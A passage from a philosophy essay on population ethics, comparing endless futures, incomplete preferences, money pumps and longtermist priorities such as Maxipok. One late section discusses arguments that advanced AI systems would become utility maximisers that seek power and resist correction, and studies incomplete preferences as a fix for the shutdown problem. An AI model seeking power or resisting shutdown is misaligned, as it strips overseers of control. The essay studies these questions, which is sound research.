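Ranking mediocre rule against extinction requires comparing worlds with people to worlds without them, which is the subject of population ethics. To test this ranking, suppose that each period now holds one generation of ten billion people, and that the numbers 10, 2 and −8 stand for each person's lifetime welfare.

On the total view, the value of a generation is the sum of its members' welfare. Extinction then prevents ten billion good lives in every generation that would have flourished, which is why total utilitarians consider it far worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Awkwardly, the view also ranks mediocre rule above flourishing if mediocre rule supports more than five times as many people, because fifty billion lives at 2 add up to as much as ten billion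 at 10. This is a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than any given population of excellent ones.

Critical-level views avoid that conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding up the results. Adding a life at exactly c then leaves the world as good as it was, and adding a life below c makes it worse. If c is 3, each person under mediocre rule counts as −1, and mediocre rule ranks below extinction even though everyone under it is glad to be alive. Critical-level views could also count against the economy of emulated minds that Robin Hanson predicts, in which many workers would be copies that last for minutes or hours. Even if each copy enjoyed its existence, its lifetime welfare might fall below c.

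*Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga 2017) uses a critical level to extend the overtaking and catching-up criteria to streams whose population varies. The leximin versions compare the worst-off people first. The setback contains people at −8 and mediocre rule contains nobody below 2, so these versions rank mediocre rule higher no matter how long the later flourishing lasts.

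Many people doubt that adding people with good lives makes the world better. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this intuition, adding a person whose welfare lies in some neutral range makes the world neither better nor worse.

If adding a person is neutral, the world without that person must be incomparable with the larger worlds that include them, rather than equally good. If adding the person at wellbeing level 4 and adding them at level 5 both left the world exactly as good, the two larger worlds would be equally good. But the second is better for that person and worse for nobody.

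Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, uses four small worlds to show how far this incomparability spreads.

| World | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | Never exists |

Neutrality implies that E is not worse than D. F is plausibly better than E, because it has more total welfare, more equally distributed. So F is not worse than D, even though Ben has lost a unit and the only other change was neutral. Gains can disappear in the same way. F is not better than G, and E is worse than F, so E is not better than G, even though Ben has gained a unit. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow both good and bad changes.

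Kieran Setiya, a critic of longtermism, defends neutrality. He ranks world peace first, the death of 99 per cent of humanity second and extinction last, but he doesn't see the enormous gap that longtermists see between the last two. Steele agrees that neutrality removes this gap, because the last two outcomes are plausibly incomparable. But world peace and extinction are then plausibly incomparable too, even though peace would be a huge gain for people alive today and everyone added later would have an excellent life. Frick's other reason for survival is the final value of humanity, but Mogensen shows that neutral additions can make outcomes incomparable even when that value is counted.

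Neutrality about adding happy people doesn't favour extinction either. People often argue that it does, because some future people will be miserable and the happy ones count for nothing. Mogensen's reply starts with one person at welfare level 5. Adding two people at level 1 is neutral. Changing their levels to −1 and 5 then seems an improvement, since one person loses 2 and the other gains 4. The original world is therefore not better than the final one, although the final one contains a miserable life.

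We can combine a neutral range with overtaking by applying the overtaking rule at every critical level in the range and keeping only the verdicts that hold at all of them. The next table gives the results. The row for negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, assumes that every future in which humanity survives contains some suffering in each generation and that human extinction also ends all other sentient life.

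| View | Flourishing or extinction? | Mediocre rule or extinction? | Misery or extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Flourishing | Mediocre rule | Extinction |
| Critical level of 3 | Flourishing | Extinction | Extinction |
| Neutral range from 0 to 5 | Flourishing | Unranked | Extinction |
| Neutral range from 0 up, with no limit | Unranked | Unranked | Extinction |
| Neutral range covering all levels | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
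| Negative utilitarianism | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

Flourishing still ranks above the setback on every row, and above mediocre rule on all but possibly the last, provided that the populations are the same size. Equal size matters most if the neutral range has no upper limit. If mediocre rule had even one person fewer in each generation than flourishing, it would come out better at a high enough critical level, and the two would be unranked. For the same reason, a setback that prevents some births may not rank below flourishing. The swing with equal ages also no longer ranks above extinction on either neutral range that starts at 0, because its average of 1 per person counts as negative at any critical level above 1.

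Torres describes a group of person-affecting positions under which even less of the comparison applies. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, since afterwards there is nobody for whom the absence of people is bad. If a superintelligence killed everyone in a week, that would be a catastrophe, but the loss of later generations would not make it worse. If everybody freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened on this view. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that people who reject the importance of the far future so firmly, including through person-affecting views, face impossibility results that create severe theoretical problems for them.

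### If different sizes go unranked

Leaving populations of different sizes unranked constrains how we compare lotteries. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) allow several value functions at once and count one lottery as at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high on all of them. They add a principle called Personal Good, which applies when each possible person has the same chance of existing in two lotteries. If everyone also has the same prospects, given that they exist, the lotteries are equally good. If some people have better prospects in one lottery and nobody has worse ones, that lottery is better.

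With a few basic axioms, and the assumption that populations made up of the same people can always be compared, these conditions leave only one kind of ranking. There must be a set S of critical levels and an increasing function f such that

u is at least as good as v if and only if, for every c in S, Σ(f(uᵢ) − c) ≥ Σ(f(vᵢ) − c).

Each sum runs over the people who exist in that outcome. This is a general form of the neutral range. It rules out both averaging welfare across people and views on which each extra life adds less than the last.

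Another principle, Negative Dominance, eliminates the range. It holds that one lottery is not better than another if no outcome of the first is at least as good as any outcome of the second. The following example uses a neutral range from 0 to 5 and sets f equal to welfare.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 2, Ben 2.5, Cal 2.5 | Ann 2 |
| Second | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Cal 2 |

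Ann has the same prospects in both lotteries. Ben and Cal each have an even chance of existing in both, but they do better in the first, so Personal Good makes the first lottery better. At a critical level of 0, the first lottery's three-person outcome scores 7 and each of the second's two-person outcomes scores 4. At a critical level of 5, the scores are −8 and −6. The order reverses, so the three-person outcome is unranked against the two-person outcomes. The first lottery's one-person outcome is also unranked against them, because it scores 2 against 4 at the lower level and −3 against −6 at the upper one. The first lottery is therefore better even though none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the second. This violates Negative Dominance. A similar example exists for any range with more than one critical level, so the range must contain only one, which makes the ranking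 complete.

Someone who wants to keep a neutral range can reject Negative Dominance, and I think that is easier to accept than it sounds. The first lottery is better because of what it offers Ben and Cal, which is an intelligible reason even if none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the second. One could also reject Personal Good, or deny that rankings of lotteries tell us anything about rankings of outcomes. But these replies don't make a very wide range attractive. Lederman and colleagues describe a policy that doubles everyone's welfare from 1 to 2 and raises the chance that a second person exists by a tiny amount. If every welfare level is a possible critical level, that tiny change prevents us from ranking the policy against doing nothing.

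The theorem covers only outcomes with finitely many people, so it does not let us compare the endless futures that we couldn't compare before. Its axioms contradict one another if we extend them unchanged to infinite populations. Under one axiom, reassigning the same welfare levels among equally many people always gives an equally good outcome, which, as we saw, conflicts with Pareto when there are infinitely many people.

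### Futures on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". For example, a great composer and a great sculptor might be on a par, since a slightly better composer would still not be clearly better than the sculptor.

Whole futures could be on a par because they realise different kinds of value. For example, permanent rule by a benevolent AI might offer safety and comfort but no self-government, while people govern themselves in a poorer, more turbulent future. The first might be worth 9 units of value a year and the second 6 on one reasonable weighting of these goods, but 5 and 8 on another. If both weightings are acceptable and neither is uniquely correct, a year of the first future is on a par with a year of the second.

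In this model, parity between years leads to parity between futures, and it persists over time. The running difference grows by 3 a year on one weighting and falls by 3 a year on the other, so no one-off benefit can settle the comparison, though a permanent gain of more than 3 a year would. With alternating streams, by contrast, every number is known and the difficulty is in adding them up. Critics suspect that supposed cases of parity are really cases of vagueness or missing information. More information about life under these two futures would help, but we might still not know how much self-government is worth.

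### Why misery ranks below extinction

Misery ranks below extinction in all but one row of the population table, because nearly everyone who is neutral about creating happy people still thinks it bad to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. The ranking doesn't depend on how much value good lives add, if any.

The exception is a neutral range that covers all levels, including negative ones. Lederman and colleagues compare this to Ralf Bader's view that we cannot rank any two populations of different sizes. On such a view, an endless future of torture is not worse than an empty one. Most people would probably consider that reason enough to limit neutrality to lives worth living.

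Lexical views, which divide welfare into a higher and a lower dimension, pose a more serious challenge. Let (a, b) stand for a life with a units of higher goods, such as autonomy or understanding, and b units of ordinary pleasure minus pain. Any difference in the first number outweighs any difference in the second, however large. A few lives at (100, 0) then outweigh any number at (0, −1), so a future with a small flourishing elite and vast numbers of people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing could be better than extinction. Mogensen uses this structure to resist the argument that the suffering of farmed chickens makes human extinction desirable. This reasoning is less plausible for severe misery, which could also count as negative in the higher dimension.

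Some people also value the existence of humanity, or of moral agents, apart from anyone's welfare. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that if human beings disappeared, the moral universe would disappear with them. If that loss outweighed any amount of suffering, even permanent misery would be better than extinction. But Mogensen argues that any minimally plausible outlook must accept that extinction would be better if a high enough proportion of future lives were horrible. Even the conservative case for preserving valuable things applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and a humanity that produced endless misery probably would not be.

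The opposite dispute concerns how much of the ranking lies below extinction. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because a person's pains count against existing while the pleasures do not count in its favour. Flourishing would then rank below extinction, along with misery. Mogensen finds a flaw in the argument by comparing two lives with two stages each. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure at both stages and no pain, (1, 1), is no worse than never existing. A life of (5, −1) seems better than (1, 1), since great happiness at one stage makes up for slight pain at the other. If so, (5, −1) is also no worse than never existing, although it contains pain.

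## How to choose between unranked options

The advice to choose the best option works only if some option is at least as good as every other. When two futures are unranked and no other available option is better than either of them, no option meets that standard, even though someone still has to choose.

### Maximal options and acceptable completions

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which means finding an option at least as good as all the others, from maximising, which means finding an option that no other option beats. The two aims usually coincide, but Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that maximising remains possible when optimising does not. A finite set of options always includes one that no other beats, as long as the ranking contains no cycles.

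*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Richard Bradley, 2015) proposes a variant called Strong Maximality and proves that it leaves at least one option to choose exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent. Roughly, this means that no chain of "at least as good" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its start. Overtaking and catching-up are transitive, so they meet this condition.

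A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one acceptable completion of the ranking. A completion fills in the missing comparisons, for example by settling how much self-government is worth compared with comfort. If every completion is acceptable, this rule permits the same options as maximality, because any maximal option can go at the top of some completion. The two rules can give different answers when only some completions are acceptable. The next example adds a third future, in which people and AI systems share power, to the earlier choice between benevolent AI rule and turbulent self-government. The numbers are yearly values, and any mixture of the two weightings is also acceptable.

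| Future | Weighting that favours comfort | Weighting that favours self-government | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rule | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Self-government | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Shared rule | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Shared rule is maximal because neither alternative beats it on both weightings. It beats AI rule on the second and self-government on the first. But it is not best on any mixture of the weightings, because at least one of the alternatives always scores 7 or more. The completion rule therefore forbids choosing shared rule, although maximality permits it.

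The argument for forbidding the choice of shared rule is that a lottery has a higher expected value on both weightings. A 40 per cent chance of AI rule and a 60 per cent chance of self-government has an expected value of 7.2 on the first weighting and 6.8 on the second. If the number of options is finite and one of them is not best on any mixture of the weightings, some lottery over the others has a higher expected value on every weighting. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance will object that neither outcome of the lottery is better than shared rule.

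*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a good reason to discount that objection. Suppose someone can take a job with $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, or let a coin toss decide between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the fixed package, even if they can't rank it against either of the other two alone. By the same reasoning, a gamble can be better or worse than a sure thing even if none of its individual outcomes is.

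### Losing a bonus in two swaps

Maximality can permit a sequence of choices that leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent holds the second of the two streams that trade places in blocks of doubling length, plus a bonus of 1. Someone offers the first stream in exchange. The two options are unranked, so the agent may accept. The agent is then offered the second stream without the bonus, which is unranked against the first, so it may accept again. It now has what it started with minus 1, which is worse under both overtaking and catching-up, and it could have foreseen this outcome.

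Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Adding a finite bonus to either future in this pair leaves the two unranked, so the agent could lose a million units in the same two steps. With the milder pair that repeats (1, 0, 0, 1) against (0, 1, 1, 0), the agent can lose at most a little under 1 unit per swap, but the swaps can go on forever. Nobody trades whole futures like this. The nearest real case is a plan that officials revise several times before it takes effect, dropping a safeguard along the way.

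Nothing forces the agent to make either swap. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore calls this pump "non-forcing" and considers it a poor exploitation scheme, because the exploiter may end up only trading one stream for the other. Gustafsson still thinks it reveals a fault. Paying for what you could have kept for free is irrational, so at least one of the two swaps must be irrational. He argues that it is the first, because by the second the stream with the bonus is no longer available and only the remaining options should count. From this he draws a rule of precaution, roughly that one should not pass up an option when doing so may lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better.

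An agent that follows this rule avoids the two-step pump but is exploited by a longer one. It starts with the first stream and knows it will get up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | Stream offered | What precaution says |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second stream minus 1 | Unranked against the first stream, so the agent might accept or refuse |
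| 3 | Second stream | Accept, because refusing may lead to the second stream minus 1 and to nothing better |
| 2 | First stream minus 2 | Unranked against the second stream, which offer 3 would bring, so the agent might accept or refuse |
| 1 | First stream minus 1 | Accept, because refusing may lead to the first stream minus 2 and to nothing better |

So the agent takes the first offer and pays 1, although it could have refused all four offers and kept the first stream without paying. This time the principles require every choice that leads to the loss, and Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete.

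### Memory, plans and refusals

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that past offers don't matter. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems* and suggests never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. In the two-step pump, an agent following this policy that has given up the second stream with its bonus will refuse the second stream without the bonus and keep the first. In the longer pump, the agent can't accept the first stream minus 2 after refusing the first stream minus 1, so refusing no longer carries the danger the precaution guards against.

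Thornley also shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, if the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between C and B, which is worse than A. The policy rules out B, so the agent has to take C. This would go against a strict preference only if C were worse than B. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have reached this choice.

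Gustafsson would call the option that the agent gave up a sunk cost. But considering sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to take a worse option, and here the agent uses its memory only to choose between options that its preferences leave open. The assumption that the agent can foresee its options is a more serious limit. If offers come unexpectedly, the agent can end up with only options worse than one it refused. However, its ignorance causes this loss, and agents with complete preferences have the same problem.

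Planning ahead gives much the same protection. At the start, the agent can keep the second stream with its bonus, finish with the first stream, or finish with the second stream alone. The third plan is worse than the first. The first two are maximal, so the agent picks one of them and sticks to it. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two desirable properties. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the two-step pump, maximality alone makes the agent unexploitable but not opportunistic. Petersen proposes a rule for choosing over time that is meant to give both properties.

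A third reply is that two unranked options are not freely exchangeable. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley starts with someone who finds a scuba holiday and a safari impossible to compare. He argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that the link between what they prefer and what they may choose is subtler than most theorists assume. One crude way to act on this is to refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement. That blocks the pump, but it also gives up gains. Suppose an agent with the second stream could swap it for the first, and then swap the first for the second plus a bonus. If it refuses the first swap because the streams are unranked, it misses a guaranteed bonus. Memory and planning therefore seem better replies than refusing every swap between unranked options.

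### A dollar in one of two boxes

Chance raises a separate difficulty. In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) considers two prizes, A and B, that someone can't rank, even if one is slightly improved. A coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B and a dollar | A and a dollar |

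On one view, it is permissible to take the left box. The contents of the two boxes are unranked however the coin landed. Someone who could look inside would have no preference, so it is hard to see why someone who can't look must have one.

The other answer is that only the right box is permissible. Both boxes give an even chance of each prize, and the right one adds a dollar. Hare compares this with a single closed box that holds A or B, which the chooser can take with or without a dollar. Refusing that dollar would be plainly irrational, and the chances are the same in both games. Hare leans towards prospectism, which applies the completion rule to gambles. An option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of the chooser's preferences. Every completion ranks each prize with the dollar above the same prize without it, so the right box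 has the higher expected utility on every completion.

Bales and colleagues defend the first answer with a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only where the action doesn't affect how likely each state is. Without that restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that they will either die or survive, that a shelter is uncomfortable in both cases, and that it is therefore permissible not to take shelter.

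They object to the appeal to the dollar with a case about a charity. If a coin lands heads, the right box holds a suit-shop voucher, a suit and a dollar, and the left box holds a casual-clothes voucher and a suit. If it lands tails, the right box holds the casual-clothes voucher and a dollar, and the left box holds the suit-shop voucher. The chooser strongly prefers casual clothes plus a suit to every other outcome. Considered item by item, the boxes give equal chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box adds a dollar. Yet the chooser should clearly take the left box, because only that box can provide both casual clothes and a suit. This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, but it doesn't undermine the argument from equal chances, because these boxes don't give equal chances of the same whole outcomes.

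Their other objection is that prospectism's verdict depends on the chances being exactly equal. If a die replaces the coin and A goes in the right box one time in six, prospectism permits either box. But turning down the dollar in the single-box game is irrational whatever the odds.

Francis and Gustafsson argue for the right box. They argue against a principle close to Competitiveness, first denying that we may always adopt the attitudes we would have if fully informed. If one gamble gives A plus a dollar on heads and only A on tails, and another gives the reverse, we know that we would prefer one of them if we saw the coin, but it would be absurd not to be indifferent between them now.

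They also show that a stronger version of the principle produces circular rankings. Under this version, one gamble is better than another if its outcome is never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find this as plausible as ordinary dominance reasoning. The example has three equally likely states and an option A+, which is an improved A. Both A and A+ are unranked against B.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
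|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble beats the second in state 1 and is unranked against it in every other state. The second beats the third in the same way, and the third beats the first. But all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes. The weaker principle, which only permits a choice and doesn't require it, avoids this cycle.

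Their positive argument uses a third outcome that is worse than both prizes in every respect. To apply it to futures, let A and B be two unranked futures and M be permanent misery.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | M |
| 2 | M | B | A |
| 3 | B | M | A |
| 4 | B | A | M |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in that M has swapped places with A or B. M can be compared with both, so swapping them between equally likely states should make no difference. The first and fourth gambles are therefore equally good. They have the same outcome in state 3, so we can ignore that state. This leaves one toss that gives A on heads and B on tails, and another that gives B on heads and A on tails, which must also be equally good. Adding a dollar to both outcomes of the second toss makes it better than the first, so the right box is better.

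Ralf Bader reaches the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and shows that no decision theory of this kind can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints. So either answer violates at least one of them.

Competitiveness looks harder to accept when futures are endless. The AI policy discussed earlier has a certain benefit of a million units and endless chaotic effects, so its outcome is almost certainly unranked against the outcome of not adopting it. By the reasoning behind Competitiveness, it is therefore permissible to turn down the million. If all our actions have such effects, it is also permissible to turn down nearly any other benefit, including saving a city from a flood. The earlier reply, which matched equally likely futures with each other, uses the same reasoning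 that favours the right box, so anyone who found that reply convincing should take the dollar.

The right-box answer covers fewer cases than it may appear to, though. Replace the prizes with the two doubling-block streams and the dollar with a bonus of b, and let p be the chance that the left box holds the first stream. The right box's expected lead up to period t is then

b + (1 − 2p) × D(t),

where D(t) is the running difference between the first stream and the second. With a fair coin, the last term vanishes and the right box is better by b. If p is 0.5001 and b is 1, the left box first goes ahead in the fifteenth block, which ends at period 32,767, and after that the lead keeps changing hands by growing amounts. Here the tiniest imbalance in the chances leaves the boxes unranked. With the (1, 0, 0, 1) pair, whose swings never exceed 1, the right box stays better as long as b is larger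 than the gap between the two chances.

### Must an AI system's preferences become complete?

Researchers in AI alignment have argued about money pumps because many of them held that an agent will follow plans that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as though it maximises expected utility. They argued that advanced AI systems would avoid such plans and would therefore be utility maximisers, which tend to seek power and resist correction. Proponents often cited "coherence theorems" as proof. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none supports the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, includes completeness among its axioms and doesn't involve exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences.

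If incomplete preferences are stable, they might help with the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor cause their own shutdown, and that otherwise do their work well. Thornley proposed creating gaps in agents' preferences by training them to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, and a small gain does not give it one, whereas an indifferent agent would shift the date for the smallest gain.

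John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such gaps will tend to close. Their example is two people who share a pizza, each of whom can veto any change to it. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can be left with mushroom even when those two swaps would have got them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

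A contract can fix this. With some probability John gives up his veto over the first kind of swap, and with some other probability David gives up his over the second. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. The pair has an incentive to sign such contracts until its preferences have no such gaps, and a single agent with the same gaps has an incentive to change itself in the same way.

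Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous. The two people must agree about which offers are likely, and they plan ahead when they sign but, oddly, not when they trade. The main weakness is that the example tests only one way of handling gaps in a ranking, the blanket refusal that also failed with the streams. An agent that plans can accept anchovy as a step toward getting pepperoni without ranking anchovy against anything.

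Even so, planners may end up behaving as if their preferences were complete. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objects that Petersen's rule only moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks a plan that it then follows as though it had a complete ranking. The lottery result from the shared-rule case supports this objection, because once lotteries over plans are available, any plan that no lottery beats is best on some weighting. Thornley's policy has a similar effect, because each refusal rules out more of the agent's later choices. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. An agent can avoid sure losses without ever deciding which of two unranked futures is better, but an observer may be unable to tell its choices from those of a utility maximiser, and its choices are what matter for shutdown.

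Long-run futures pose a further obstacle to completeness. Bales and colleagues argue that finite minds can't hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a person needs only a procedure that yields a ranking on demand, just as a calculator works out sums without storing them all. But no explicit rule that respects Pareto and finite anonymity ranks every pair of endless streams, so no such procedure could cover them all. An agent could still fill gaps as offers arrive, but its ranking would then depend on the order of the offers.

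### Very different futures, both permitted

When the only options are two unranked futures, maximality permits either, however different they are and however many people live in them. A government choosing between benevolent AI rule and turbulent self-government, for example, may make either one permanent. If adding people at every welfare level from 0 up is neutral, flourishing and extinction are also unranked, so maximality permits choosing extinction over flourishing. The completion rule permits it too, because extinction ranks best at a high enough critical level. Most people would find this intolerable. The unlimited neutral range is probably to blame, since neither rule would permit extinction if the ranking placed flourishing above it.

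Some permissions do come from the choice rule itself. Under maximality, two governments with the same values and evidence may lock in opposite futures without either making a mistake. One government may also trade the second stream and its bonus for the first stream, and its successor may then trade the first stream for the second without the bonus. Each trade is permissible by itself, but together they lose the bonus. Remembering past choices prevents this only if the successor knows what its predecessor turned down and treats that refusal as its own.

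## Which priorities for action survive

People who set priorities for AI policy or philanthropy disagree about how futures rank and how likely each one is. Under one demanding test, a priority is supported if it beats the alternatives on every acceptable ranking and every acceptable probability estimate, and only permitted if it beats them on some. This test extends the completion rule from values to probabilities.

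Whether a priority survives depends on the alternatives. Work on pandemic prevention might be better than doing nothing on every estimate and still be worse than some other use of the same money.

### Maxipok and a world government

Bostrom once proposed a much simpler guide, called Maxipok. Anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this by splitting the value of an action in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and count catastrophe as zero. If P₀ and K₀ are the values when we do nothing, and P₁ and K₁ the values when we act, then

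gain in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term, the existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely, and it is the only term that counts under Maxipok. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from making the surviving future better or worse.

The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. With K₀ set at 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Following Maxipok would mean creating the government despite the net loss of 0.04.

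Both terms grow in proportion to K₀, so as long as K₀ is positive, the government is the worse choice however valuable the future is. The ranking is more sensitive to the probabilities. If the same 1 per cent threat returned every century and the government kept removing it, the total risk avoided would pass 5 per cent after six centuries, and the government would become the better choice. Even with a single century of risk, the government would be better if the harm to civilisation had less than a one in five chance of lasting. Someone who finds these estimates as reasonable as the original ones should treat the options as unranked.

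Maxipok would be right if Dichotomy held. Dichotomy is the premise that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one near zero value and one very high, and that nothing we do can move an outcome outside them. Trajectory impact would then be tiny. Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in value.

One argument for Dichotomy is that a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent, as its members work out what is best and become rich enough to pursue it. People soon run out of selfish uses for money, so the very rich might spend almost all the rest on moral goals. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that those goals may be mistaken, and that some selfish desires, such as the desire to be the richest person alive, have no limit when many people share them. A dictator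 might also learn what is good and not care, or arrange never to hear the arguments.

Dichotomy would also follow if value had a low ceiling and most surviving civilisations came close to it. A hundred billion free and very happy people seem to have a large part of the value that any future could have. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to approach and high enough that the world is not already close to it, which is a narrow range.

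Or the best use of resources might be so much better than the others that only near-perfect futures have much value. The evidence for this is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, most of us would probably not give up ten years as good as our best moments for three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade. We should accept that trade if the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than anything we have known.

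Even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, groups with different values may divide the resources of space between them. If the group that uses its share best controls 30 per cent, the future achieves roughly 30 per cent of what was possible, and raising that share to 31 per cent improves the future without preventing any catastrophe. This seems enough to refute Dichotomy unless one group controls all the resources.

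Another defence of Maxipok is that nothing short of extinction has lasting effects. But that would support only keeping some civilisation going, even if it consisted of AI systems that had replaced us. It would leave no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, which defenders of Maxipok usually treat as a high priority.

### One point of risk or a better future

For example, suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and let K be the average value of the future if civilisation survives, on a scale where extinction is 0 and steady flourishing is 1. One programme cuts the risk to 9 per cent, which is worth 0.01K. Another leaves the risk unchanged but raises K by 0.02. Civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to benefit, so the second programme is worth 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

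| Average value of survival, K | Cutting the risk by 1 point | Raising the value by 0.02 | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.018 | Raising the value |
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | Raising the value |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | Raising the value |
| 1.8 | 0.018 | 0.018 | Equal |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.018 | Cutting the risk |

Raising the value is the better programme for every K from −0.5 to 1, so people who disagree about whether survival is good at all can still agree on this priority. But for someone who thinks civilisation could become three times as good as steady flourishing, K may be as high as 3. The programmes are then unranked, and the test permits both.

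The comparison treats the improvement as a fixed amount. If the second programme instead made the future 2 per cent better than it would otherwise have been, it would be worth 0.018K and would be the better choice for every positive K. We would then only have to compare percentages. The first programme raises the chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent, which is less than 2. The benefit of giving a well-motivated group a larger share of space is probably proportional in this way, because it grows with what the group can achieve, but the benefit of ending one particular injustice may not be.

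The improvement also has to last. At K = 1, it needs at least a 56 per cent chance of lasting to beat the cut in extinction risk. If acceptable estimates of that chance run from 30 to 90 per cent, the programmes are unranked even though everyone agrees about K.

The overtaking rule can still rank two actions against each other when it cannot rank one of them against doing nothing. Suppose that survival would lead to the endless swing in which each age lasts twice as long as the one before. On this scale, the swing's average up to year t keeps moving between about −0.2 and 0.4, so the rule does not rank it against extinction, and cutting the risk of extinction is unranked against doing nothing. Yet raising the value still ranks above cutting the risk, because its lead, averaged over the years up to t, keeps moving between 0.014 and 0.020 and so stays above zero.

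### Survival and lasting misery

Preventing extinction beats doing nothing if K is positive, but K may not be positive on some acceptable rankings, such as negative utilitarianism or a view with a high critical level. A low ceiling on value is a further problem if misery has no matching floor. Such a floor is hard to believe in, because making a hell ten times as large seems to make it about ten times as bad. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, our descendants could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system were close to the ceiling, filling all those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia would be good. Any chance of that outcome above about 1 in 10²² would then make survival bad in expectation. This is a good reason to doubt low ceilings, but anyone who keeps one has to accept this result or argue that misery has a floor.

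Extinction would also kill about eight billion people. Under the overtaking rule, that loss is finite and cannot outweigh a lasting difference in average value. But it is decisive for people who give no weight to later generations, so they too can support preventing a violent extinction. The test therefore supports survival for anyone who is confident that future lives would be good enough on average, and for many people who care only about those alive now. It merely permits survival as a priority for someone who takes seriously a ranking on which the average future is bad.

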